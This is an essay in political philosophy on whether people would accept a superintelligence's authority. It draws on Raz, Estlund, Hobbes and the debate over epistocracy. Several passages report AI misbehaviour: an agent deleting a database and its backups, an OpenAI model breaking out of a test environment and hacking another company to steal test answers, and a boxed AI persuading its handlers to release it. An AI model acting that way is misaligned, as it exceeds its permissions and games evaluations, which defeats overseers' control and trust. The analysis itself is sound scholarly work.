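# Would people accept a superintelligence's authority because it is more intelligent than they are?

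## What it would mean to accept a superintelligence's authority

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and persuasion. No such system exists yet. Some people expect that humans would obey one simply because it was more intelligent than they are. Evidence about voters, institutions and users of present-day AI can help answer whether people would accept its authority, which is a question about psychology and politics. Whether they ought to accept it is a separate question in political philosophy, since people have often accepted rulers who had no right to rule.

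Suppose a superintelligence tells a parliament which budget to pass, and the parliament passes it. Members accepted the AI's authority only if they voted for the budget because it told them to. They might instead have believed what it said, taken its advice after weighing it, or complied out of fear. An observer could not tell from the vote which reason they had.

### Belief, advice, fear and obedience

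A member who believes the AI treats its word as a good reason to think something is true, such as that the budget will halve unemployment within three years, just as patients treat a doctor's diagnosis. Philosophers call this kind of expert standing theoretical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a practical authority gives people reasons to act, because it has the standing to issue directives that others ought to follow because they come from that source. Believing the AI doesn't settle how a member will vote, since a member can accept every forecast and still reject the budget because it cuts pensions.

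Believing an AI comes closer to accepting its authority when its statement is about duty. Some theorists, including Heidi Hurd, hold that political authorities are experts on what people have a duty to do. On that view, a member who believes the AI when it says "you ought to pass this budget" has already accepted most of what its authority would involve. But a listener who finds the mistake in an expert's statement no longer has reason to follow it, and most people do not think of laws that way. A driver who is sure that 60 miles per hour would have been a wiser limit than 55 still has to keep to 55.

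Hobbes set out another difference between advice and command in *Leviathan* (1651). A counsellor argues from the benefit to the listener, while a commander says "do this" "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Hobbes thought nobody has a duty to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. That reason fits a parliament badly, since the harm of a bad budget falls mostly on other people. He allowed that counsel turns into command if the listener has promised to follow it. A parliament could make such a promise by passing a law that commits it to whatever budget the AI recommends, which would turn the AI's recommendations into commands.

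A parliament could also pass the AI's budget out of fear, without the AI having any authority over it. An earlier version of the entry on authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of power that works wholly through threats and offers. A parliament that passes the budget in return for a cure for cancer is making a trade and need not accept the AI's authority. David Enoch, borrowing an example from David Estlund, imagines a dictator's child who gives orders, knowing that the father's government will respond to any refusal with violence. People have a reason to do what the child says, but few would call the child an authority.

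A milder case is a country that obeys an AI because its hospitals and banks can no longer run without one. David Hume argued against the idea that people tacitly consent to a state's rule by living there. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. But people do sometimes bind themselves to avoid terrible outcomes, as soldiers do when they agree to surrender in exchange for their lives. Dependence on an AI would therefore make it harder to tell whether people had consented, but it would not rule out consent.

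The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff defines obedience as doing what someone says "because he tells you to do it". Most theorists add that the reason to obey is independent of content, meaning that it comes from who issued the directive and holds across a wide range of things the directive might have required. Joseph Raz, whose account of authority has been the most influential of recent decades, further argued that an authoritative directive replaces some of the considerations a person would otherwise weigh, rather than being weighed alongside them. The directive can replace only a narrow range of considerations. For example, a manager's instruction settles which task an employee does this morning, but not whether to do something dangerous or immoral. A parliament could likewise treat an AI's directives as final only on the budget.

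Accepting a ruler's authority means treating its directives as binding. We can detect acceptance by asking what a member would do on finding an apparent error in the budget. A member who treated the AI's directives as advice would vote no, and one who was afraid would vote yes for as long as the threat lasted. A member who accepted the AI's authority might object but would still vote yes.

Someone has de facto authority when enough people treat their directives as binding. Legitimate authority is authority that its holder has a right to, whether or not anyone recognises that right. Social scientists who follow Max Weber, however, use "legitimate" for rule that people believe to be rightful, while philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, use it for rule that meets some standard of justification. A survey in which most citizens said they would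 obey an AI would be evidence of legitimacy only in Weber's sense. Philosophers also disagree about what the right to rule contains. It may be only a permission to issue and enforce rules, or it may include the power to create duties, so that a parliament would do wrong by passing a different budget from the one the AI had chosen. The claim that people should obey a superintelligence depends on its having the power to create duties.

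### What counts as superintelligent

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. A chess computer does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They achieve things no individual could, but they do worse than single people in many fields and are too loosely joined to count as one intellect.

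*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill that Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, sets a lower threshold than Bostrom's. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matched people would have no claim to obedience based on superior intelligence, so Bostrom's stricter definition is the relevant one here.

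"Intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this literature. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses it to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An observer cannot tell which goals a system has from its intelligence in this sense.

AI in late 2026 does not meet Bostrom's definition, though it has surpassed the best humans in parts of mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Humans cannot read the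 proof, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Mathematicians therefore believe a result whose proof they cannot follow, but they believe it because programs checked the proof, not because Claude helped produce it. No such program exists for a national budget. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are much less dependable. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes one that ran into a problem during a routine job and deleted a company's database and all its backups, and an unreleased OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company to steal the answers to the test.

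### The argument

The expectation that people would obey a superintelligence rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence would make better public decisions than any human body.
2. People would recognise this.
3. People accept the authority of whoever they recognise as deciding better.
4. So people would accept a superintelligence's authority.

The argument assumes that a superintelligence will exist. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) make the same assumption in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* and ask what would follow for government.

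Premise 1 does not follow from the definition, because Bostrom compares a superintelligence with the best individual brains, while a parliament can draw on committees, civil servants and a whole society's complaints. But he thinks a superintelligence would do better than humans at policy and long-term planning, and that people could therefore delegate many decisions to it. He also suggests that it might outdo all humans combined at scientific research. If the same were true of public policy, premise 1 would hold.

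There are everyday reasons to doubt premise 3, the claim about human beings. In July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he would not want to entrust his own medical fate to it without a human doctor involved (transcript, *Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). This is one man's preference, and a doctor who consults an AI can give a patient the benefit of both. Still, Altman considered the machine better at the task and did not want to entrust himself to it, a combination that premise 3 rules out.

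If premise 3 said that people *ought to* accept the authority of whoever decides better, the argument would conclude that they ought to accept a superintelligence's authority. It would then be a defence of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Evidence about how people behave can support or undermine the original premise, but it has little bearing on this version.

Both versions also leave out a premise they need, that the AI's goals serve the people it governs. When Bostrom writes that a superintelligence would be better at policy, he means that it would know which means are "most effective in attaining given aims", which leaves open what the aims are. If a superintelligence's goal was to enrich the company that built it, the better it was at drawing up a budget, the worse off the citizens would be. Bostrom himself warns that developers might build a system to serve only its creators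 or those who commissioned it. Even for an adviser, Hobbes made it the first condition of a good counsellor that his interests not conflict with those of the person he counsels.

For people to accept a superintelligence's authority, it is enough that they believe its goals serve them, and the AI itself could persuade them of this. But that belief must be true for the AI to have any right to their obedience because it decides better for them.

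### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

People might build a superintelligence that was never meant to govern. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes several types, summarised in Katja Grace's reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. The parliament could ask it how a budget would affect employment, then make the decision itself. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, so the parliament might order it to close the deficit in five years without raising unemployment. A sovereign acts in the world on its own judgment, often with long-range objectives, and would settle the budget without waiting for instructions.

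Bostrom's three types describe how a system operates, but authority depends on how people treat it. A sovereign may therefore not be a ruler, despite its name. Grace points out that an AI that worked in an office and never tried to take over anything would also be a sovereign in this sense. But if members enacted each of an oracle's answers because the oracle had given it, the oracle would have de facto authority over the budget without ever having issued an order.

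Bostrom thought there was only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. A command such as "run the economy well" shows why, since it leaves nearly everything to the genie. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* separates the two by limiting a genie to orders of bounded scope and letting it question its user before and during the work. A genie might also describe its plan and wait for approval. Grace doubts that this would help much. A large decision has too many consequences for anyone to hear them all, so the genie would have to choose which to mention, and it could warn people only about the ones it already suspected they would mind. A parliament that voted on such a summary would rely on the AI's judgment about what to include.

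### Power by consent

Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns an AI taking power against people's will. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence might kill other agents or block their attempts to interfere. He said it might also persuade them, and that one locked in an isolated computer might talk its handlers into letting it out.

At the Federal Reserve conference, Altman described how people could give an AI authority without anyone forcing or planning it. He imagined an AI so capable that an American president could do no better than to follow its recommendations, even without really understanding them. He also imagined reaching that point at OpenAI and putting the AI in charge of the company. He said each such decision might be right on its own, but society would still have handed a large part of its decision-making to a system that nobody fully understood. By October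 of that year, he was more worried about AI persuading people accidentally than about it taking over intentionally, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman asks when a president or a chief executive will be unable to do the job without AI, and adds that this would not mean an AI chief executive. His remarks are conjecture, and his company sells these systems. A president could rely heavily on AI and still only be taking advice, if they check each recommendation against the alternatives and find nothing better. Authority passes to the AI when the president stops checking and treats its recommendation as settling the matter.

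Locked computers and off switches are precautions against an AI that seizes power. They offer no protection if the people who control these safeguards want the AI to govern. Whether anyone should want protection in that case depends on whether the AI would have a right to the power those people gave it.

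## Whether knowing better gives a right to command

### Rule by the wise

Plato gave the classic argument that knowledge gives a right to rule. In the *Republic* he held that questions about how to govern a state have true answers, that most people can never learn them, and that political authority should therefore belong to philosophers, who can. He also feared that ordinary people would follow leaders who are good at manipulation but have no insight into the good, as Lippert-Rasmussen summarizes in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012). A supporter of rule by AI could reuse the argument from knowledge almost unchanged. But the fear of manipulation counts against such a supporter, because a superintelligence would by definition be excellent at persuasion and might have no insight into the good.

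Plato's student Aristotle doubted that the wisest few should rule even if everyone knew who they were. In book III of the *Politics* he compared the many to a feast to which all the guests contribute, which can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. He added that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), illustrates the feast point with a college entrance test. The best student would score lower alone than in a team with the next few best, even though each new member lowers the team's average. The wise therefore need to be wiser than every larger group that includes them, not just wiser than everybody else.

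The mathematician Condorcet later found a different reason to favour large groups. If voters choose independently between a right option and a wrong one, and each is right slightly more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), calculates that a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time does worse than a majority vote of more than 2,633 people who are each right 52 per cent of the time. So even a very accurate AI might not beat an electorate that met Condorcet's conditions. Mulligan doubts that real electorates meet them. Voters influence one another, and when they are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

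Aristotle allowed one exception, for a person who so far exceeded all the others in virtue and political capacity that no comparison was possible. He would be like "a God among men", and asking him to take turns at being governed would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. Aristotle concluded that the only course left was for everyone to obey him gladly and for him to be king for life. Ancient philosophy has no closer counterpart to a superintelligence. Human advisers might be as little help to such a system as five-year-olds would be to the best student in the entrance test.

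But Aristotle's king surpasses other people in virtue as well as ability. Aristotle thought that not every kind of superiority gives a claim to office. A tall man has no better claim than a short one, and the best flutes should go to the best players, not to the best born. Intelligence is more relevant to government than height, but intelligence in Bostrom's sense, skill at finding means to ends, is only part of what Aristotle required. He was also thinking of someone who already lives in the city. Greek democracies banished citizens who had become too powerful, and Aristotle thought it would be wrong to do this to a person of outstanding virtue. He added that a legislator would do better to arrange the state from the start so that it never needed to banish anyone, which is still an option for people who have not yet built a superintelligence.

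### Consent and comprehensible grounds

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that mastery comes from "consent of men" and not from "difference of wit". He was replying to the first book of the *Politics*, where Aristotle held that nature fits some people to command and others to serve. Hobbes wrote that very few people are so foolish that they would not rather govern themselves, and that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight those who distrust their own wisdom. Even if nature had made people unequal, he argued, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so each person must acknowledge the others as equals.

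Much of this depends on humans being alike. Hobbes had argued two chapters earlier that one man may have a quicker mind than another, but that the differences are small overall. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than any person, and it might well win a fight. Not everyone would insist on equal terms with a machine they knew to be far cleverer, either. But Hobbes's claim that mastery comes only from consent doesn't depend on the two sides being alike. If he is right, an AI's intelligence may give a parliament an excellent reason to put it in charge, but the AI has no authority until the parliament does so. Refusing might therefore be foolish, but it would not be disobedience.

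In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving almost every adult one vote and the better educated more than one. He hoped to stop the largest class from passing laws without having to justify them to anyone else. He also thought that political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. Estlund finds the proposal formidable because it keeps the many contributors whom Aristotle valued while giving extra weight to the knowledgeable few. It also avoids having to identify the wise, since it is much easier to find out who has a degree.

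Mill required the extra influence to rest on grounds that the person with less of it "can comprehend" and see to be just. He thought people need not resent a privilege open to anyone who could show they met its requirements. A citizen who could not follow an AI's reasoning about the budget might still understand why it had extra votes, for example because its economic forecasts had been right for twenty years. But no human could earn the same privilege, however hard they studied. An AI with enough votes to pass a budget alone could also legislate without persuading anybody, which Mill wanted to prevent the largest class from doing.

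### The expert and the boss

Estlund has given what Mulligan, who rejects it, calls the best-developed attack on epistocracy. It begins by laying out the epistocrat's case in steps:

1. There are better and worse answers to political questions, whatever the voters decide.
2. Some people know these answers better than others do.
3. Therefore, those people should have political authority over the others.

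Many democrats attack step 1 by saying that political views are a matter of taste. As Lippert-Rasmussen explains, Estlund thinks this would undermine their own position, because if there are no standards for judging political decisions, a democrat cannot say that it is wrong to jail dissenters, or that democracy is better than despotism. Step 2 doesn't require anyone to be infallible, and people can be moral equals while knowing different amounts about politics. In an earlier essay, *Making Truth Safe for Democracy*, Estlund observed that Socrates avoided authoritarian conclusions by denying that a few people know the political truth much better than the rest. Anyone who believes in a superintelligence that governs better than humans can't avoid those conclusions in the same way.

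Estlund therefore rejects step 3. He calls the move from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound (2006), he likened it to reasoning "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." His answer to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), gives the example of a nutritionist, who may know exactly what diet would be good for someone but still has no right to impose it.

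An epistocrat could state the missing premise, that whoever knows best should rule. The argument would then be valid, and the dispute would be over whether the premise is true. Caplan defended something close to it in *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), writing that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since the size of a majority isn't obviously a better claim to rule than knowledge, but Estlund doesn't base his case for democracy on numbers.

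Estlund holds that nobody has authority over another person without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. This is a version of public reason, the idea that political power is legitimate only if it rests on grounds that no one could reasonably reject. A qualified view may be mistaken. Estlund says that someone who denies that the pope has special moral knowledge might be wrong but isn't crazy or vicious, so others may not rule him on the ground that the pope knows best. Other objections don't count, such as the complaint that a form of government fails to make the objector king or gives too much power to the fairies. Reasonable people would dispute any proposed set of political experts, so Estlund concludes that comparisons of citizens' political wisdom cannot justify giving some of them authority over the rest.

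Caplan thought this came close to making democracy win by definition. The objection has some force because Estlund's conclusion depends on which views count as qualified, and he never says in general which ones do.

Mill's plan is a hard case for Estlund because it seems unreasonable to deny that education helps people to govern. He accepts that a better-educated population would rule more wisely, other things being equal, but denies that the educated part of an existing population would necessarily do so, since education may go along with traits that cancel its benefits. If most graduates are rich and white, their shared biases might outweigh what they have learned. Estlund calls this the demographic objection and counts it among the best reasons for rejecting the literacy tests that once kept many poor black citizens in the American South from voting.

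A follower of Mill could give the extra votes to a sample of graduates that matched the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the sample might still include too many racists, which no practical test could reveal, or might have some damaging trait that nobody has thought of. For example, highly educated people might be more sexually frustrated and rule as puritans. Estlund thinks the objector doesn't have to show that any of this is true, only that the suspicion is not unreasonable, given the history of arrangements that favoured some citizens over others. According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), the standard view among democratic theorists is that epistocracy fails because people reasonably disagree about who is wiser and because of this worry about bias.

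Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, treat the worry as a general problem of selection. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may be at higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to those already in danger. Similarly, political knowledge might improve everyone's vote, even if the people who have it vote worse on average than those who don't. Some may have learned the candidates' positions because they move in affluent circles, and absorbed the attitudes of those circles too. Ingham and Wiens conclude only that advocates of epistocracy have given no reason to expect it to work better than universal suffrage, not that universal suffrage works better.

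An AI has no class or gender, but people would still have to select it by something they could measure. Ingham and Wiens warn against comparing real democracies with a rule that gives power to whoever would decide best, because that rule is better by definition. The same problem arises if we define a superintelligence as the best decision-maker and then ask whether it should decide. A real parliament would be choosing a system that had passed certain tests, and the training that produced its high scores might also have produced a dangerous trait that the tests did not detect. The OpenAI model that stole the answers to its test is some evidence for this possibility.

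### Whether the requirement rules out too much

Mulligan argues that the demographic objection counts against every form of government, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. A reasonable person could suspect that ordinary electorates have biases that outweigh the advantage of numbers, and there is evidence for this. Caplan found that American voters underrate the benefits of markets, foreign trade and saving labour, and are too pessimistic about the economy. Several studies found that racism lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. Mulligan would therefore count an objection as reasonable only if there is at least some evidence for it, and would exclude suspicions about traits that nobody can name.

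Lippert-Rasmussen objects that such suspicions are applied inconsistently. A society must have either equal or unequal votes, and an unknown bias might distort decisions under either, so the mere possibility of bias is no reason to reject only one of them. He also points out that most supporters of democracy accept denying children the vote, even though an electorate of adults may spend too much on the diseases of old age and too little on schools.

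Estlund argues that equal voting needs less justification than unequal voting. A citizen who loses a majority vote is subject to the majority only in that decision, whereas unequal suffrage places some people formally and permanently under others. Mulligan answers that the natural starting point is no government, and that citizens already live under officials they have little practical control over. This answer works less well as a defence of an AI ruler than of Mill's graduates. Voters can eventually replace the politicians who appoint officials, but a superintelligence with final authority over the budget would be permanently above every citizen unless parliament kept the power to dismiss it.

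Lippert-Rasmussen also shows that Estlund's requirement permits some epistocracies. In a country where almost everyone is a Nazi, the requirement would not stop a few decent citizens from ruling the rest, because Estlund does not count Nazi views as qualified. Estlund could accept this result, but he would then differ from other epistocrats only about whose objections to ignore.

How Estlund would draw that line matters a great deal for a superintelligence's claim to authority. Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether a view qualifies by meeting a fixed standard or by comparison with other views. If views are compared, the arrival of a far wiser being could disqualify every human objection. Under a fixed standard, ordinary adults would keep their right to a justification however clever the machine became. The fixed standard is more plausible, because people don't lose their claim to be given reasons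 when someone cleverer is born.

Lippert-Rasmussen's own argument against step 3 applies even if everyone agrees on who the experts are. What a ruler can achieve depends partly on who the ruler is, because people may resist decisions they had no part in, or put less effort into carrying them out. Suppose an AI's budget would cut unemployment by three percentage points if everyone paid the taxes it set, but people evade them and the cut is only one point. Parliament's budget is less skilful, but people pay its taxes, and it cuts unemployment by two points. The country is then better off with parliament in charge, even though the AI knows better. Lippert-Rasmussen does not think such cases are especially unlikely. A superintelligence would presumably foresee the evasion, but its best plan might be to give advice and leave the decision to parliament.

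### A right to competent government

Brennan defends a moderate epistocracy without relying on step 3. He claims only that incompetent people should not be in charge, not that experts should be. He asks readers to imagine three juries. One ignores the trial, another decides by wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a man for being a Muslim. None of them has authority over the defendant, even if he is guilty. Brennan infers that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. Elections also impose momentous decisions on people who did not choose them, including children and resident foreigners, so he proposes that citizens should have to pass an exam before they can vote.

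Brennan agrees that political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. For the sake of argument, he grants that a voter exam would fail this requirement, because reasonable people would disagree about the pass mark. But a voting age fails it too, since some 17-year-olds are more competent than some adults. He considers a voting age a minor injustice and enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries a serious one. He thinks exams would probably lead to better policies but admits that nobody knows, partly because parties might rig them to exclude their opponents' supporters.

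Brennan's principle gives less support to rule by a superintelligence than it might seem to, because it requires only that decision-makers be good enough, not that they be the best available. Defendants have a right to a competent jury, which need not be the best jury possible. Similarly, a parliament that had studied its budget carefully would satisfy the principle even if an AI could have written a better one. A defender of AI rule could reply that competence depends on the alternatives. Brennan bases his principle partly on a right not to face undue risk, and a surgeon who operates by hand when a machine would halve the number of deaths may be violating that right. By this reasoning, a human government that performed as well as ever could become incompetent once an AI could govern better. But the surgeon can use the machine without obeying it, and a parliament can consult an AI in the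 same way. Brennan also requires decision-makers to be morally reasonable, which a very intelligent system might not be.

Parents may overrule young children because they know better, and a superintelligence might be further above adults than parents are above children. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) takes this comparison seriously and considers whether people have a right not to live under others' legal power unless they have the same power in return. Adults' right to run their own lives has exceptions when someone is incompetent enough and another person could prevent serious mistakes. The right to an equal share of political power might have similar exceptions. But Estlund doubts that a gap in competence is enough, because nobody may take over a capable adult's decisions merely by being more capable. Children fall below a threshold of competence, and building a superintelligence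 would not push adults below it. The political case is harder, though, because bad political decisions also harm other people. Estlund says democrats must answer this challenge, but does not try to answer it in the paper.

### A ruler that is not a citizen

Estlund rejects ranking people by wisdom, but his objection covers comparisons "among citizens", and a superintelligence would not be a citizen. If parliament ranked its judgment above everyone's, no one would have to accept that a neighbour's judgment was better than their own. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* goes further, arguing that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI.

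The bar, however, follows from a requirement that applies to any authority over other people. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that those who know best may come from outside the political community. Foreigners who could govern a country more wisely than its own citizens would still owe those citizens a justification they could accept, and so would an AI. Rule by an AI would probably also bring back comparisons among citizens, because some people would have to choose the AI, test it and decide when to switch it off, and everyone else would have to accept their judgment.

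An AI could meet Estlund's requirement if no reasonable person could deny that it decided better. Brennan says no reasonable person could object to a voter exam if indisputable evidence showed that it identified competent voters, though he treats such an exam as science fiction. A superintelligence might supply such evidence for some parts of a budget. If it had predicted tax receipts almost perfectly for decades, only an unreasonable person would prefer the treasury's forecast. As Lippert-Rasmussen notes, Estlund rules out ranking people by their wisdom about what ought to be done, but not by their technical knowledge.

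A budget also settles how much the young should pay for the old, and how much growth to give up for cleaner air. No later event would prove the AI right about these questions the way tax receipts prove a forecast right. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can be a basis for legitimate authority, but that on many complex political issues nobody has robust enough expertise. A superintelligence might have it. Innerarity (2023) disputes the assumption that better data and more computing power would enable AI to take charge of politics. As long as reasonable people can doubt an AI's judgment about what a budget should aim at, it has no authority over the budget as a whole under Estlund's requirement, even if the doubters are wrong.

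Estlund's requirement is necessary for authority but not sufficient, so even an AI that no reasonable person could doubt would not have authority on that basis alone. Even if everyone agreed that the AI would write the best budget, showing that parliament had to pass it would take a further argument. Raz tries to supply that argument by linking authority to how well obedience serves the people who obey.

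## Whether people could tell that a superintelligence decides better

Raz's "service conception" of authority starts from reasons that people have whether or not anyone rules them, such as reasons to care for the sick and to keep children out of poverty. According to its central claim, the normal justification thesis, an AI has authority over citizens in the usual case if they would act on these reasons more successfully by treating its directives as binding than by working out for themselves what the reasons require.

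Raz added that directives should rest mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. An AI could not claim authority for a budget designed to make its developer rich. Acting correctly on the matter must also be more important than deciding for oneself, so an AI that was excellent at matching couples would not have authority over whom people marry.

On this theory, a directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons behind it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board has already weighed the benefits against the risks, so a member who accepts its authority does not weigh them again. The benefit of obeying depends on this replacement. A more accurate AI can improve a citizen's decisions only where the two disagree, so a citizen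 who overrules it every time gains nothing.

Raz's theory favours a superintelligence more than Hobbes's or Estlund's does. Hobbes required consent and Estlund required a justification that no reasonable person could reject, but Raz's thesis depends mostly on results. Raz thought that even reasonably just states claim more authority than the thesis gives them. Some citizens know more than their government about particular matters, which limits the authority of any human government. A superintelligence would know more than every citizen about nearly everything, so its authority could extend further than any state's has. Raz allowed that other moral considerations may count against an authority that passes his tests, and he acknowledged in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) that many people found his account implausible.

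### Weighing advice and obeying it

The legal philosopher Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to...*, rejected the normal justification thesis both as a guide to whom a person should obey and as an account of the right to rule. A patient whose doctor recommends eating more fruit can benefit from the doctor's knowledge by giving the advice great weight, without giving up the freedom to decide. Himma argues that this freedom is valuable, so it makes sense to keep it whenever giving it up would bring no extra benefit. *Against Deference to Authority* defends a similar alternative, an automatic habit of obeying that people can break, and argues that it probably leads to better outcomes than setting one's own reasons aside. A parliament with this habit would routinely pass the AI's budgets but stop at one that looked disastrous.

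Himma thinks people already hesitate to defer to experts. Patients with cancer or AIDS often check their doctors' advice against recent research, and many people jaywalk or speed when it suits them. These examples are impressions rather than data, and some of those patients may be making a mistake. Still, the examples give some reason to doubt that people readily let a more knowledgeable source replace their own judgment.

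Himma makes an exception for cases where the gap in ability is large and the weaker party knows it. A patient who can't evaluate a doctor's advice may do serious harm by second-guessing it, and might do better to obey. A superintelligence would fit this exception better than any human expert, as long as people knew how far it surpassed them. His case for weighing advice rather than just obeying it is therefore much stronger when an AI is slightly better than people than when it is vastly better.

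Himma's argument about the right to rule doesn't depend on the size of the gap in intelligence. He imagines an adviser who is infallible about morality and always tells people to do what it requires. People ought to do what the adviser says, but only because it is right, and they would have the same duty if the adviser said nothing. Himma also argues that knowing someone's duty gives no permission to enforce it. A 16-year-old has many moral duties, and parents may punish the child for neglecting those duties because the child owes them obedience, but strangers usually may not. So an AI that correctly judged that citizens should pay more tax would not gain a right to collect it.

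The example of an infallible adviser makes this argument look stronger than it is. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, describes a doctor on a plane who cannot resuscitate a passenger having a heart attack but can direct another passenger through it. Viehoff says that the helper ought to follow the doctor's orders because the doctor gives them. The doctor might be wrong about a step, and the helper should probably follow the order anyway. Himma's adviser always orders the right action, so that example cannot show whether the order itself gives someone a reason to act.

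Raz gave expertise a smaller role than the thesis suggests. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gave him the example of a financial expert whose instructions would give a client a better retirement than the client's own choices. Darwall thought it obvious that the expert had no right to the client's obedience. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) reports that Raz agreed. Once the expert has named a pension fund, a client who trusts the expert also believes that it is the best fund. The expert then no longer knows better than the client which fund to choose, so the thesis does not apply. By the same reasoning, an AI that only knew which budget was best would be an adviser to parliament and would have no authority over it.

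But directives can do more than report an expert's opinion. A law that tells everyone to drive on the right gives each driver a new reason to do so, and a speed limit makes a vague boundary precise. Himma accepts that people have a duty to obey directives that coordinate them. A budget also coordinates people, since ministries and employers need to plan around the same figures. But a directive coordinates people only if they follow it, and they may follow parliament's budget as readily as the AI's.

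McBride adds that Raz thought the expert gives a conditional instruction, that if the client is to invest in a pension fund, it should be this one. To tell the client to invest unconditionally, an expert would need to know a great deal about the rest of the client's life. A superintelligence might know that much about a whole country. But Raz insisted that the client must also be able to know that the expert has this knowledge.

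### Obeying an expert and appointing one

Viehoff distinguishes two claims that arguments for epistocracy often treat as one. One is that expertise itself gives experts a right to be obeyed. The other is that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from something other than expertise. A finance minister's powers come from the constitution, so a mediocre minister has the same powers as a brilliant one. If the wrong candidate gets the job by mistake, citizens must obey that candidate, not the one who should have been chosen.

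The source of the AI's authority affects who has to recognise its superiority. If its authority came from its expertise, citizens would have to be able to recognise that expertise. If parliament appointed the AI to an existing office, only those making the appointment would need to judge its ability, and citizens could benefit from its better decisions without being able to tell that they were better.

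Viehoff denies that experts have a right to any office. The fastest runner may deserve a prize, but that doesn't settle what the prize should be. He accepts that voters and constitutional designers have some reason to choose reliable office-holders, but they must weigh it against the value of deciding as equals and allow for their own mistakes in judging reliability. These mistakes matter more for a rule that will last a century than for an appointment of a few years, because a country's problems change and may call for different abilities. A parliament that gave an AI control of one year's budget would therefore take a much smaller risk than one that wrote the AI into the constitution.

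### How reliably people would have to choose

Viehoff defends a duty to obey experts with a version of Raz's service argument, in which obedience compensates for a person's own unreliability. People can get this benefit only if they can pick out the expert, so he adds an identifiability condition, which requires them to be sufficiently more reliable at recognising who has authority over them than at judging the matter itself.

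Suppose a citizen decides political questions correctly 60 per cent of the time. One AI is a true expert and is right 95 per cent of the time. Another claims to be an expert but is right only 20 per cent of the time. If the citizen picks the true expert half the time and always obeys the chosen AI, the proportion of correct decisions is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%.

The citizen would do better alone, even though one of the AIs is far superior. If *p* is the chance of picking the true expert, obeying the chosen AI is as accurate as deciding alone when 95*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 60, which gives *p* = 40/75, or about 53 per cent. In general, this break-even chance is the citizen's accuracy minus the false expert's, divided by the true expert's accuracy minus the false expert's.

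| Citizen alone | True expert | False expert | Break-even chance of picking the true expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 20% | 53% |
| 60% | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 95% | 0% | 63% |
| 60% | 95% | 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 95% | 20% | 80% |

Viehoff thinks people usually need to be quite a bit better at recognising experts than at judging the underlying question. In the original example, citizens who judge the question correctly 60 per cent of the time would do equally well by deferring if they recognised the true expert 53 per cent of the time. This break-even point is below 60 per cent because a citizen who picks the false expert still gets the right answer a fifth of the time. If false experts are always wrong, the break-even point rises to 63 per cent and Viehoff's claim holds.

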